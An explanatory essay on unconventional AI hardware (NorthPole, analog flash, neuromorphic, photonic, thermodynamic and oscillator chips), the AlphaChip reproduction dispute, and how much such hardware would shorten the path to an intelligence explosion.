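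Faster memory raises the limit only in proportion to its bandwidth. *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026) gives a bandwidth of 2,048 GB per second for each stack of the newest memory. Nvidia's Rubin processor has eight stacks, which would allow about 234 tokens per second. Arithmetic has been improving faster than memory. Between 2012 and 2022, the speed of Nvidia's processors at 64-bit arithmetic rose 80-fold, while their memory bandwidth rose 17-fold.

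Serving many users at once narrows the gap, because the processor can read the weights once and use them for everyone's next token. If it had to read only the weights, about 280 users would be enough to use the B200's full arithmetic capacity. But it also has to read each conversation's stored intermediate results, called the key-value cache, which users can't share. The table assumes a cache of 1 GB per user.

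| Users | Total tokens per second, reading weights only | Total tokens per second, reading weights and caches |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 114 | 113 |
| 10 | 1,140 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 11,400 | 4,700 |

With these caches, each token requires reading at least 1 GB, so the total cannot exceed 8,000 tokens per second, however many users there are. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the caches can be about as large as the model, and that models which reason at length before answering run into the memory limit more often because they generate many more tokens.

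The problem is much smaller when a model reads a prompt, because it can process all the prompt's tokens together. For the language model Qwen3, *FengHuang* (2025) finds that writing text takes roughly 100 times as many bytes per operation as reading a prompt. Training is like reading in this respect.

Moving data also uses energy. Fetching a number from an external memory chip takes roughly 100 times as much energy as fetching it from memory on the processor, according to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*. This gives designers a reason to keep data nearby even when they have bandwidth to spare.

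### Today's chips already depart from the classic design

A classic von Neumann machine has one processor, which carries out one instruction after another. A graphics processor (GPU) such as the B200 has thousands of small arithmetic units that apply the same instruction to many numbers at once. It also has some fast memory on the chip, so it can reuse data several times before fetching more.

The systolic array in Google's TPU chips takes reuse further. It is a grid of multipliers, each of which passes numbers to its neighbours. The chip fetches a number only once, then uses it in a multiplication at every step as it moves across the grid.

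Cerebras makes chips the size of a whole silicon wafer, which leaves room for a lot of memory beside the arithmetic circuits. Cerebras and Groq, another chip company, originally hoped to do without external memory. Ma and Patterson, who work at Google, report that language models soon outgrew the memory on these chips, and both companies had to add external memory.

Designers can also add processors to the memory. Ma and Patterson distinguish processing in memory, which puts both on the same piece of silicon, from processing near memory, which puts them on separate pieces close together. Processing in memory gives more bandwidth per watt, but they recommend processing near memory for data centres. Processing in memory requires software to divide a model into pieces of 32 to 64 MB that rarely need to communicate, while processing near memory allows pieces about 1,000 times larger. Processors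 made on the same silicon as memory are also slower and use more power, because the manufacturing process is designed for memory.

### NorthPole

IBM's NorthPole is a digital chip that keeps data close to the circuits that use it. Each of its 256 cores has its own memory and arithmetic circuits, and all of a model's weights are stored on the chips that use them. Each chip can read its own memory at 13,000 GB per second but has only 224 MB of it, so a language model has to be split across many chips, each passing a small set of results to the next.

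DeBole, Appuswamy and colleagues (2025), in *A Scalable NorthPole System with End-to-End Vertical Integration*, ran a language model with 8 billion weights on 84 NorthPole cards. The system served 28 users at once, each at 2.8 milliseconds per token, or about 360 tokens per second. The cards and their servers used 10 kilowatts, or about one joule per token. With 4-bit weights, the model averaged 56.8 on 19 benchmarks, compared with 56.4 for the original 16-bit version, so the lower precision did no visible harm. IBM extrapolated from this measurement to get its figure of 30 kilowatts for a full rack running three copies of the model.

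These are good results for a chip made with an older 12-nanometre process, but they don't show that NorthPole beats a current GPU, because DeBole and colleagues did not run the same test on one. At 4 bits each, the model's 8 billion weights take up 4 GB, which a B200 could in principle read in half a millisecond. GPUs are slower than this in practice, but memory bandwidth alone would not stop one from matching NorthPole's speed on this model.

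NorthPole's main obstacle is its memory capacity. IBM calculates that a model with 120 billion weights would need 440 cards in two racks. The caches also have to fit on the chips, so when DeBole and colleagues doubled the maximum conversation length from about 2,000 tokens to 4,000, they had to halve the number of users.

### Analog computing inside the memory

An analog chip can avoid fetching the weights altogether, because the memory cells that store them also do the multiplication. Each cell stores a weight as a conductance, G, which measures how easily current flows through it. When the chip applies a voltage V to the cell, Ohm's law gives a current of G × V. If several cells share a wire, Kirchhoff's current law says that their currents add up. The total current on wire j is therefore

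Iⱼ = G₁ⱼV₁ + G₂ⱼV₂ + … + GₙⱼVₙ.

For example, 0.2 and 0.1 volts across conductances of 3 and 5 microsiemens give 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1 microamps. A grid of cells computes such a sum on every wire at once, and so multiplies a list of inputs by a matrix of weights. Most of the computation in running a neural network is this kind of multiplication.

Earlier analog chips had the weakness of holding few weights. To fit more, Narayanan, Vasilopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *3D-NAND-CIM*, a paper from IBM and Micron, bonded a processor chip onto flash memory, the kind used in phones, which stacks its cells in many layers. Their prototype holds about 24 million weights, at 4.8 million per square millimetre. That is about 12 times the density of the best earlier chip in their comparison and more than 70 times that of the others made with non-volatile memory. At this density, 70 billion weights would fit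 on fewer than 20 chips the size of NorthPole, whereas IBM needs a rack of 288 NorthPole chips for a model that large.

Narayanan and colleagues tested the prototype on an image-recognition network with 11 million weights. The chip did the matrix products, and ordinary software did the rest. On CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten categories, the network's accuracy was 95.96%, compared with 96.39% for software alone. On the 100-category version, it was 76.57%, compared with 79.8%. The loss comes from noise in the cells. Each has 16 possible conductances, but errors in setting and reading them reduce the effective precision to between 3 and 4 bits. It is unclear how well a large language model would tolerate this noise.

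The chip also needs converters to turn currents back into digital numbers. The converters and other supporting circuits use energy and, by the paper's estimates, take up 5 square millimetres, while the memory cells take up only about 0.25. The prototype achieves up to 4.2 trillion operations per second per watt, less than some earlier analog chips. A B200 drawing 1,000 watts would achieve about 4.5 trillion if its arithmetic units were fully busy. The comparison is rough, since the analog figure covers only part of a computer and has lower precision, but it suggests that analog chips would help most where a GPU would spend its time waiting for memory.

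### Neuromorphic computing

Neuromorphic chips are inspired by the brain, where a neuron uses little energy until it sends a signal, called a spike. Each artificial neuron keeps its state in local memory and sends a message only when it spikes, so the chip can skip much of the work when few neurons are spiking.

*Neuromorphic Principles for Efficient Large Language Models on Intel Loihi 2* (Abreu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a language model with 370 million weights adapted to run on Intel's neuromorphic chip. Nearly all its weights are in matrices whose only values are zero, a positive constant and its negative, so the chip can add and subtract instead of multiplying, and can skip the 35% of entries that are zero. The neurons exchange 16-bit numbers instead of simple spikes, so the resemblance to a brain is fairly loose.

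Loihi 2 generates an estimated 41.5 tokens per second and uses an estimated 0.405 joules per token. On a Jetson Orin Nano, a small Nvidia computer for robots and similar devices, two other models of roughly the same size generated 13 to 15 tokens per second and used at least 0.72 joules per token. The Loihi figures come from a preliminary implementation. The model on Loihi averaged 39.6 on six language tasks before its conversion, while one of the Jetson models, Qwen2, averaged 51.1, so some of the energy saving may come from running a less capable model.

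Loihi 2's advantage is also limited to generating text for one user. When Abreu and colleagues used the same 370-million-weight model to process long prompts, Nvidia's H100 was up to 13 times as fast as Loihi 2 and used about a quarter of the energy per token. The larger obstacle is that standard language models don't suit Loihi 2, so someone has to design and train a different one.

### Photonic computing

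Light can compute the same sums as electric currents. A patterned surface spreads the light from each point of an input over many points of an output, where the waves add together. If designers match the pattern to a matrix of weights, light passing through the surface multiplies the input by that matrix.

Researchers at UCLA have used this to generate images. Digital diffusion models start with random noise and remove it over hundreds or thousands of steps. Optics & Photonics News reports that the optical system needs only one snapshot and performs comparably to digital generators. But light waves don't normally affect one another, so a photonic computer needs electronics or special materials for any step that isn't a sum. Converting signals between light and electricity also uses some of the energy that computing with light saves.

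Some designs use light only for communication. The company Great Sky builds analog neural networks from superconducting circuits that exchange optical signals. According to its press release, published by Business News This Week as *Great Sky’s High-Speed AI Chips Analyze Fusion Plasmas*, its chip kept up with recordings from a fusion experiment at a million samples per second. The release omits the chip's accuracy and energy use, including the energy for the deep cooling that superconductors need.

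### Computing with noise

Ordinary chips spend energy suppressing random electrical noise. When a program needs random numbers, the chip has to generate them, which *Taming non-equilibrium thermal fluctuations in subthreshold CMOS circuits* (2026) describes as requiring complex circuitry with thousands of transistors. A thermodynamic or probabilistic computer uses the noise itself to produce random numbers.

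A circuit that fluctuates in this way spends more time in low-energy states than in high-energy ones. If a voltage x has energy ½ax², then in the long run it varies around zero with a variance of

kT / a,

where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. Setting a and measuring how much the voltage varies therefore gives 1/a without any division. The same works for many connected voltages. If their energy is ½xᵀAx, where A is a matrix, their variances and covariances are proportional to the inverse of A, which a digital computer has to work out in many steps.

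Precise results take time because the machine has to average over many fluctuations. Measuring a variance to within about 1% takes roughly 20,000 independent samples. The method seems better suited to problems where a random sample is the answer, as in image generation.

The startup Normal Computing has built a chip called CN101 on these principles. *Developing a world-first thermodynamic computing chip* (2026), from ARIA, the British research agency that funds the project, reports that the first test, in August 2025, succeeded. It gives no measured comparison with a GPU and says it is unclear how far the approach can scale. When Normal Computing announced the chip's design, it spoke of using "up to 1000×" less energy on certain tasks, but ARIA treats a thousandfold gain as a target on the company's roadmap. In January 2026, *Energy-Time-Accuracy Tradeoffs in Thermodynamic Computing* (2026),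 which has a co-author at Normal Computing, still called the efficiency advantage a hypothesis. Fortune (2026) reports that the company has raised another $50 million.

Other results come from simulation. *Generative thermodynamic computing* (2025) simulated a machine whose natural motion turned noise into images such as handwritten digits. A large version would be difficult to build because every voltage may need to influence every other. *Thermodynamic Diffusion Inference with Minimal Digital Conditioning* (2026) notes that the number of connections then grows with the square of the number of values, so 10,000 values would need around 100 million connections. It proposes a way to avoid this, but its ten-million-fold energy saving is theoretical.

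### Unconventional AI

The best-funded of these ventures is Unconventional AI, which raised $475 million in December 2025 at a valuation of $4.5 billion. Its founder, Naveen Rao, previously sold an AI chip company to Intel. He describes the approach as "dynamical systems", in which many simple elements influence one another until they settle on a result.

The company's first public demonstration was an image generator. Unconventional AI's *Un-0* says that the model uses Kuramoto dynamics, a standard description of how oscillators such as pendulums or electronic circuits fall into step. In its usual form,

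dθᵢ/dt = ωᵢ + Σⱼ Kᵢⱼ sin(θⱼ − θᵢ),

where θᵢ is the phase of oscillator i (how far it is through its cycle), ωᵢ is its natural speed, and Kᵢⱼ is how strongly oscillator j pulls on it. The model starts the oscillators at random phases and lets them influence one another, then a decoder turns the final phases into a picture. Training finds settings that lead to realistic pictures. The released versions make images of 32 × 32 or 64 × 64 pixels.

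Physical oscillators would follow the equation without calculating anything. But Unconventional AI released Un-0 as software, so an ordinary computer has to calculate how the oscillators move. Shepherd (2026), in *Startup's 'oscillator-based' AI technology could be 1,000 times more energy efficient*, reports that engineers claim Un-0 could be 1,000 times more energy-efficient than existing methods based on Stable Diffusion, an image generator. The released model shows that simulated oscillators can generate images, but the energy saving is still a projection.

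By October 2026 Unconventional AI had developed its first test chip and nearly finished a second, according to CNA's *Unconventional AI buys Israeli chip startup NeuReality to speed product development*. Rao had expected the research to take three years, and credited AI tools with speeding it up. Neither CNA nor the company's announcements give measurements from the chip. Globes' *Energy efficient chip co Unconventional AI buys Israel’s NeuReality* describes the technology as already 1,000 times more efficient than Nvidia's, but also quotes Rao as saying the company is "chasing" that improvement. The company's slides, in Krishnamoorthy's *The next substrate for intelligence*, call it a goal for the next five years.

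A thousandfold gain in one component would improve the efficiency of a whole computer by much less. If a chip used a thousandth of the energy for work that accounts for 90% of a system's consumption, the whole system would still use about a tenth as much as before. Rao makes a related point when he calls the goal a systems problem as much as a physics problem. In *AI+HW 2035*, Chen, Cong and colleagues (2026) also aim for a thousandfold gain, but over ten years and from improvements to models, software and chips together.

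### Reversible and quantum computing

Reversible computers are designed to recover energy that ordinary chips lose as heat. Most logic gates destroy information. For instance, an AND gate that outputs 0 could have had any of three inputs. Rolf Landauer showed in 1961 that erasing a bit must release at least kT ln 2 of heat, about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature. A reversible gate, whose inputs can always be worked out from its outputs, has no such minimum.

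Today's chips lose far more than this, mostly by charging and discharging tiny capacitors. Charging a capacitor abruptly to voltage V wastes ½CV², where C is its capacitance. Raising the voltage gradually over a time t wastes only about

(RC / t) × CV²,

where R is the resistance of the circuit and t is much longer than RC. If t is 20 times RC, the loss falls to a tenth. The circuit can then return much of the stored energy to its power supply and use it again. The main obstacle is that saving energy this way makes each operation slower, so a machine needs more circuits to do the same work in the same time.

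Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy* describes Ice River, a test chip from Vaire Computing that reuses part of its energy and includes the power supply this requires. *An Energy-Efficient Adiabatic Capacitive Neural Network Chip* (Raghav, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2025) applies gradual charging to a neural network. Both chips are early demonstrations and are a long way from running a large language model.

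Quantum computers are designed to solve certain problems in far fewer steps than ordinary computers. Describing n quantum bits takes 2ⁿ numbers, and one operation can change all of them. But reading the answer gives only n ordinary bits, so an algorithm has to make the wrong answers cancel out first. People know how to do this for some problems, such as factoring large numbers and simulating molecules. Nobody knows how to get a comparable gain in training or running a language model, and loading billions of weights into a quantum computer could use up any time saved.

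In October 2025, Google announced that its Willow quantum chip had completed a physics calculation 13,000 times faster than Google estimated a leading supercomputer could. The calculation has little to do with AI. Errors are the main obstacle to longer quantum calculations, because correcting them takes many physical quantum bits for each reliable one.

Ordinary methods can still use less energy than non-von Neumann computers on optimisation problems. University of Minnesota's *Coupled-oscillator-based Ising chip COBI proves significantly superior in key benchmarking tests* describes a comparison of an oscillator chip, quantum annealers (quantum machines designed for optimisation) and software solvers. The annealers used the most energy because they must be kept extremely cold. The oscillator chip, COBI, is a physical device, so it is better evidence for oscillator hardware than Un-0 is,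 though only for optimisation.

### Has anyone trained a frontier model this way?

Google trains its Gemini models on TPUs, so systolic arrays have already been used to train frontier models. No one has reported training a frontier model on NorthPole or on analog, neuromorphic, photonic, thermodynamic, reversible or quantum hardware. NorthPole ran an 8-billion-weight model, but only after ordinary training. DeBole and colleagues then spent up to two weeks adapting the model to 4-bit weights on eight Nvidia H100 GPUs.

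Training is harder for most of these machines because it keeps changing the weights, usually by tiny amounts. A flash cell with 16 evenly spaced levels can't record a change smaller than about 7% of its range. Narayanan and colleagues also had to erase a whole block of cells and reprogram them one at a time, and flash memory wears out after many rewrites. Training needs extra memory for intermediate results too, and a chip like NorthPole has little to spare.

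These chips could still help with the later stage of training, which uses tasks with checkable answers. GPUs could update the weights while these chips generated the model's attempts, which is the work that memory limits most. A digital chip such as NorthPole could load the new weights after each update. A flash-based analog chip would have to reprogram its cells each time, so it would suit a finished model better than one still in training.

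## Would work on new hardware speed an intelligence explosion?

A new kind of computer can bring a seed AI nearer just by making some part of the work cheaper or faster, even if it is never used to train a frontier model. How much this would help depends on what researchers currently lack and on how quickly ordinary computers and software are improving anyway.

When computing is cheap, people who don't know how to design a good program can sometimes train a larger network or search through more candidates instead. In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom expected better hardware to reduce the understanding that people need to build machine intelligence, and to make brute force more likely, according to *Superintelligence 27*, a post from an online reading group on the book. But in a brute-force search for a seed AI, a computer a thousand times as fast could search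 strings of code only ten bits longer in the same time.

Cheap computing also allows more experiments, which matters most if the compute bottleneck is severe. Once AI systems do research themselves, it also allows more of them to run, or each one to run faster. Salamon (2011) pointed out that biological minds think at a fixed rate, whereas people can move a software mind to a faster machine. Faster copies are more useful than extra copies when each step of a project depends on the result of the one before. Ten copies may then finish hardly any sooner than one, but a copy that thinks ten times as fast gets through all the thinking in a tenth of the time.

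### The hardware overhang

A hardware overhang is a stock of computing power that a newly found AI method could use at once. Suppose a laboratory can afford 1,000 chips, and the first human-level AI needs all of them, so the laboratory can run only one copy. If researchers instead took ten more years to find the right method, and chip performance per dollar doubled every two years, the same budget would run 32 copies. Muehlhauser and Bostrom (2014), in *Why We Need Friendly AI*, called this a "computing overhang" and thought that the number of AIs could quickly pass the number of people.

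Shulman and Sandberg (2010), in *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, used the idea to examine an old forecast. Several researchers had argued that computers would exceed the processing power of a human brain within a few decades, that the software for human-level AI would follow within another two, and that human-level AI would probably exist before 2060. The step from hardware to software is doubtful. In *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), a summary of their argument, Sandberg wrote that better hardware had helped with chess, text processing and computer vision, but that better software had often helped more. Since 1970, he wrote, hardware capacity had risen a billionfold and the number of people in computer science twentyfold, but machine intelligence had not improved as radically. He suspected that progress depended on rare, sequential insights, and thought that 10,000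 people working for a year probably could not beat 1,000 people working for ten.

They concluded from this that if hardware is the main limit, the first human-level AI will arrive early and need nearly all the computing its makers can afford. The makers won't be able to run many copies, so at first the explosion can go only as fast as the supply of hardware grows. If software is the main limit, they expected the first human-level AI to arrive late, when hardware is far better than it needs, and the explosion could be sudden. Sandberg thought it hard to argue coherently for an explosion that is both late and smooth.

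Better hardware would bring a seed AI sooner if hardware is the bottleneck. If software is the bottleneck, better hardware may not change the date much, but it would enlarge the hardware overhang and make the intelligence explosion faster.

The overhang argument assumes that the extra computing would otherwise go unused. A commenter on *Superintelligence 6*, an earlier post from the same reading group, found this odd because if hardware is cheap and useful, developers should already have been using a lot of it to make up for poor software. Another commenter replied that the right method might be so different from its predecessors that it doesn't work at all until suddenly it does. The first commenter's objection has since become stronger. Leading laboratories already train their models on about as much computing as they can get, and the large gains from bigger training runs suggest that hardware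 and ability are more closely linked than they seemed in 2010.

But the way people now build AI creates a different kind of overhang, because the computers used to train a model can then run a great many copies of it. In Shulman and Sandberg's early, hardware-limited case, an intelligence explosion could therefore begin less gradually than they expected. Chips that run trained models cheaply would enlarge this overhang even if they couldn't be used for training.

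### Three feedback loops

Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes three ways better AI could lead to even better AI. In the software loop, AI improves algorithms, data and scaffolds. In the chip technology loop, AI does the research and design work of companies such as Nvidia, the chip manufacturer TSMC, and ASML, which makes the machines that print chips. In the chip production loop, AI and robots build more factories and more chips. The table gives Forethought's estimates, which it calls very rough.

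| Loop | Main delay | Chance that progress accelerates through this loop alone | Room to increase effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | About 3 months to train a new model | 50% | 10¹² |
| Chip technology | Many months to adapt factories and print chips | 65% | 10⁶ |
| Chip production | Years to build factories | 80% | 10⁵ on Earth |

These estimates apply once AI does all the relevant work, and they exclude human obstacles such as regulation. The estimated chance of acceleration is 75% for software and chip technology together, and 90% for all three loops. The high figure for chip production is based on the argument that if robots can build everything needed to make robots, then twice as many robots can build new ones twice as fast, and any improvement in their design speeds up growth further.

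The estimates of room for growth come from comparisons with people and with physics. Forethought supposes that training the first AI to match top human experts takes 10²⁹ operations, compared with about 10²⁴ for a person's learning. Matching human efficiency would therefore be a 100,000-fold gain, and Forethought guesses that a further ten-millionfold gain might be possible. Of the millionfold gain it considers possible in chip technology, it expects only about a hundredfold from the current kind of chip. The remaining factor of about 10,000 would require chips that come close to Landauer's limit, the minimum energy for erasing a bit. This is the strongest reason to think that radically different computers would eventually matter.

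However, they would probably matter late. Forethought expects AI to automate software research first, because the work is entirely virtual and laboratories can collect the training data from their own staff. Chip research involves more varied tasks, specialised knowledge passed from master to apprentice, and physical experiments. Delays vary within each loop. A factory can often start printing a new chip design straight away, but an improvement to ASML's machines has to go into new equipment before it affects any chips, and basic materials science can take much longer. In the software loop, algorithms designed for new hardware have some of the longest delays. A non-von Neumann computer may need both new materials and new algorithms, which would put it among the slowest parts of two loops.

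The value of work on new hardware therefore depends on how strong the software loop is. If software alone can drive progress a millionfold within months, as in Forethought's "rapid" scenario, the explosion may be well under way before a new kind of chip is manufactured. In its "bumpy" scenario, software improves about a thousandfold and then slows, and further progress must wait for hardware. A better computer developed by then would shorten that wait.

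### What AI has done in chip design

The best-known use of AI in the chip technology loop is AlphaChip, a Google system that decides where to put components on a chip. A chip has large components, called macros, such as blocks of memory, and a great many small logic cells. Their positions affect how much wire the chip needs, how fast it runs and how much power it uses. AlphaChip divides the chip's area into a grid and places the macros one at a time. Another procedure then arranges the small cells in clusters. Finally, the system calculates

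cost = wire length + ½ × density + ½ × congestion,

with each quantity on its own scale, and training makes low-cost layouts more likely. This cost is a quick substitute for finishing the design and measuring the result, which takes much longer.

Google's researchers reported in *Nature* in 2021 that the method produced layouts in under six hours that were at least as good as those of human experts. Google has used it in several generations of TPU. Each AlphaChip layout covers one block of a chip. *That Chip Has Sailed* (Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean, 2024) lists 10 of these layouts in the TPU v5e, 15 in the v5p, 25 in the next generation, Trillium, and 7 in Google's Axion processor.

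Other researchers had trouble reproducing the results. In 2023, a group including Chung-Kuan Cheng and Andrew Kahng tested Google's method against simulated annealing, an old technique that makes random changes and accepts fewer of the bad ones as it runs. Igor Markov, a chip-design researcher, cited that work in a critical review. Communications of the ACM gives the run times he took from it: 32.31 hours for Google's method, 12.5 hours for simulated annealing, and three minutes for a commercial tool from Cadence.

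Goldie and colleagues replied that Cheng's group had not run the method properly. AlphaChip is supposed to learn from earlier chips, but the group had not trained it on any before the test. For one processor design, a system without this training took 48 hours to get close to the result a trained one produced in 6. The group had also used 26 processes to collect experience instead of 512, stopped training too early, and tested the method on older chip technology. *Nature* investigated the paper and published an addendum to it in September 2024. Goldie and colleagues say that this upheld their work. Markov answered that nobody could reproduce the results without Google's private training and test data, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Google DeepMind publishes paper refuting criticism of AI chip design platform AlphaChip*.

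Cheng, Kahng and colleagues dealt with most of these objections in *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (2023, revised in late 2025). They started from the trained AlphaChip model that Google released in 2024, added a newer chip technology, gave the system twice the suggested amount of training, and used 256 processes to collect experience. They also improved the simulated annealing. Across nine cases, annealing needed less wire in seven and reached a lower (better) value of the objective function in six, while AlphaChip did better on one measure of timing in six. On one version of a processor called BlackParrot, AlphaChip used 21,507 processor-hours, annealing used 896, and the Cadence tool used fewer than 3.

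The same processor shows why the cost formula is an imperfect evaluator. AlphaChip was trained to lower this cost, and its layout scored 0.97, compared with 1.26 for a human expert's. But when Cheng and colleagues completed both designs, the human layout needed 22% less wire, used slightly less power and had better timing.

Both sides could be partly right. A system trained on many TPU blocks might do well on new TPU blocks but poorly on unfamiliar designs. Google's repeated use of AlphaChip suggests that its engineers find it helpful. Goldie and colleagues describe an internal blind study from 2020 in which AlphaChip beat one leading commercial tool on 13 blocks, lost on 4 and tied on 3. But licence terms prevent them from publishing the full comparison, and the public tests provide no evidence that AlphaChip is better than older methods in general.

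Google trains its Gemini models on TPUs, so an AI system has already helped design the hardware for other AI systems. This is weak recursion, because people design nearly everything about the chip and a better Gemini does not by itself produce a better AlphaChip. Anna Goldie and Azalia Mirhoseini left to start Ricursive Intelligence, which said at its launch that it aims to create a cycle in which AI models design chips that train better models, which then design better chips (Ricursive Intelligence, 2025). The company has since raised $300 million at a valuation of $4 billion.

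There is time to save in chip design. According to *Partnering with Ricursive Intelligence*, by Sequoia Capital, an investor in the company, a leading-edge chip takes 18 to 36 months to design and costs $600 million or more on the most advanced process it lists. According to Infobae's *Startup de exGoogle recaudó 300 millones de dólares* (2026), Ricursive optimises a whole chip at once instead of dividing it into blocks, and Goldie talks of designing a chip in a week. Faster design could make custom chips worthwhile for uses that can't justify them now.

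But a faster design process would not shorten the loop by the same factor. Suppose a chip takes 24 months to design and another 12 to manufacture and install in large numbers. A one-week design would reduce the total from 36 months to just over 12. etn.se's *AI ska ge snabbare chipdesign* explains that the work Ricursive wants to speed up begins only after people have settled the chip's specification and architecture, written its logic and verified it. If those earlier stages take half of the 24 months, the total falls only to about 24 months. In January 2026, CIOL's *Ricursive’s $4B Valuation Tests Investor Faith in AI-Designed Chips* noted that the company had no commercial chip and no public benchmarks.

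### The case for non-von Neumann computers

Work on non-von Neumann computers would bring a seed AI sooner only if four things are true: computing power limits progress, the new computers would speed up the work that matters, they would arrive in time, and extra effort would bring them forward instead of duplicating work that would happen anyway.

"The pace of AI progress is dictated by hardware," Goldie said when Ricursive Intelligence (2026) announced its funding. Her company sells chip design, so she has a reason to think so, and Forethought considers it plausible that software could keep accelerating on fixed hardware. The constant-elasticity function from the discussion of bottlenecks gives an estimate of how much additional computing would help. With equal weights for labour and computing, ten times as much computing makes research between 1.8 times (if ρ is −1) and 3.2 times (if ρ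 is 0) as fast. If AI has already increased research labour a thousandfold, the same increase in computing makes research between 3.2 times (if ρ is 0) and 9.9 times (if ρ is −1) as fast. So computing probably does limit progress, and it would do so more once AI researchers were plentiful.

The new computers must also speed up the right work. If a fraction p of a workload runs s times faster and the rest doesn't change, the whole runs

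1 / (1 − p + p/s)

times faster. Take the later stage of training, in which a model attempts tasks with checkable answers. Suppose that generating the attempts takes 80% of the time and updating the weights takes 20%. If a new chip generates attempts 100 times faster, the whole stage runs 1 / (0.2 + 0.008), or 4.8 times faster. An infinitely fast chip would raise this only to 5. And if this stage accounts for half of a laboratory's computing, all its work together gets done only about 1.7 times faster.

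This example relies on the generous assumption that the chip is suitable for the 80%. Among the machines described earlier, that is most plausible for digital chips like NorthPole.

These chips might also make a single copy of a model think faster than a larger number of GPUs could. A laboratory can buy more GPUs to run more copies, but to speed up one copy it has to split the model between chips, which then spend time waiting for each other. Sandberg (2018) observed that computing power seems far from any fundamental limit, whereas communication has already reached its maximum speed. Signals can't travel faster than light, so beyond some point the only way to reduce the delay is to move the parts closer together. If research depends on long chains of thought, as Sandberg suspected in 2010, a computer that makes a single AI think ten times as fast could be worth more than its total output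 suggests, although the AI would still have to wait for its experiments.

### How much time would a faster computer save?

Suppose a new design gives ten times as much computing for the same money. If ordinary hardware doubles in performance per dollar every two years, it would take 3.3 doublings, or 6.6 years, to catch up, so the new design seems to give its owners a lead of that length.

But progress in AI depends on effective compute, which also grows when companies buy more chips and write better software. In March 2025, Forethought used an estimate from Epoch AI that effective compute was growing tenfold a year. At that rate, a tenfold gain from new hardware saves one year. The table compares the two-year doubling with the more recent rates for chip supply and software progress that Cunningham and colleagues cite.

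| Growth without the new design | Growth per year | Time saved by a tenfold gain |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware doubles every two years, nothing else improves | 1.4-fold | 6.6 years |
| Chip supply grows 3.3-fold a year, software doesn't improve | 3.3-fold | 1.9 years |
| Same, and software improves 1.5-fold a year | 5-fold | 1.4 years |
| Same, and software improves 3-fold a year | 10-fold | 1 year |
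| Same, and software improves 10-fold a year | 33-fold | 8 months |

With Cunningham and colleagues' preferred estimate for software, a threefold gain each year, a tenfold gain from new hardware would again save one year. The figure of 6.6 years applies if spending has stopped growing and software has stopped improving. A new kind of computer would be most valuable then, so work on it is a form of insurance against a slowdown. If an intelligence explosion had already begun and effective compute were doubling every month, the same tenfold gain would save just over three months.

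The table also assumes that the new design speeds up everything a laboratory does. In the earlier example, a chip that was 100 times faster at generating attempts made the laboratory's work as a whole only 1.7 times faster. When effective compute grows tenfold a year, a gain of that size takes less than three months.

When new hardware arrives matters as much as how large a gain it provides. Suppose a seed AI needs 10,000 times today's effective compute. At tenfold growth a year, ordinary progress gets there in four years. If a computer that provides a further tenfold gain is ready after two years, that level is reached after three years instead of four. If the computer is ready after three and a half years, it saves only six months, and if it takes five years, it saves nothing. The 10,000 is invented, and nobody knows the real figure or whether any amount of computing would be enough, but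 the same reasoning applies whatever the figure is.

New kinds of computer tend to take a long time to develop. Unconventional AI aims for a thousandfold gain in efficiency over the next five years. If effective compute kept growing tenfold a year, it would rise 100,000-fold in that time without the company's help. A thousandfold gain would then add the equivalent of three more years of progress, but only if it applied to all the computing work and a seed AI had not already arrived.

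AI might shorten the wait for new chips. Designers now have to guess which programs people will be running years later. *Computer Architecture's AlphaZero Moment* (2026) proposes an automated search that would evaluate thousands of possible designs in weeks, instead of the months or years a human team takes, so that designers could match a chip to current programs. The approach has not yet been demonstrated. It would also apply to conventional chips, and faster progress in those would give any rival hardware more to catch up with.

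### Would extra effort make a difference?

Even if a new computer would help, someone deciding whether to work on it needs to know what would happen without them. Investors have already put hundreds of millions of dollars each into Unconventional AI and Ricursive, and Nvidia's investment arm has backed Ricursive. Demand for computing gives these companies a strong reason to hurry. Goldie told an audience that demand would grow at least 10,000-fold in five years. If chip supply kept growing at its recent rate of 3.3-fold a year, it would grow only about 390-fold in that time. Her company benefits from such a forecast, but even a gap a tenth as large would attract a lot of money to anything that seemed able to fill it.

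More funding doesn't reliably speed up progress. *Superintelligence 6* examines renewable energy, where public funding rose steeply around 1980, and finds surprisingly little relationship between funding and several measures of progress. The analysis was brief and covered only one field, and research can take many years to have an effect.

The record in semiconductors is more hopeful. Forethought reports that each doubling of total research effort on hardware has led to about five doublings of computing per dollar. If that ratio held for small additions, 1% more effort would give about 5% more computing per dollar. When effective compute grows tenfold a year, a 5% gain equals about eight days of growth. But 1% of the whole industry's research is a very large project, and the ratio is an average that includes many improvements to conventional chips. A speculative design is more likely to achieve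 nothing, though a successful one could do far better than the average.

Timing further reduces the value of extra effort. In the example with the 10,000-fold threshold, if a new computer arrived after one year instead of two, the threshold would still be reached at three years. If the computer arrived after three and a half years instead of five, the threshold would be reached six months sooner. In this simple calculation, extra effort helps only if the computer would otherwise have arrived after three years. A more realistic calculation would give earlier arrival some value, since researchers could use the extra computing in the meantime to find better software.

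New chips can also take the place of old ones instead of adding to them. If the most advanced factories are already full, each wafer used for an experimental chip could have made GPUs, so the new design increases the supply of computing only if it does more useful work per wafer than they would. Designs that can use older factories don't have this disadvantage. IBM made NorthPole with an older process, and analog chips that use flash memory could use different factories altogether. For someone who wants to increase the world's supply of computing soon, this may be a better reason to support such designs than their theoretical efficiency.

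### Software and factories built for existing chips

A better computer may not spread quickly, because software, AI research and manufacturing are built around the chips people already use. Programmers have spent years writing and tuning software for GPUs, researchers have chosen kinds of model that run well on them, and factories have equipment and procedures for making them. Chip companies are also cautious because a mistake in a finished chip is very expensive. Goldie and colleagues say that even after AlphaChip was beating human experts on the usual measures, they had to work for a long time before the TPU team trusted it enough to use its layouts. AlphaChip changed only where the parts went, so a design that replaces the parts themselves will need much more trust.

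AI could rewrite the existing software for a new chip. The task suits AI because the work can be checked reliably. The new program should give the same results as the old one, and its speed is easy to measure. Human programmers might need years to do the same work, which has protected established chips from competitors. If AI can do it in days, a laboratory could adopt a new digital chip soon after the first ones arrive.

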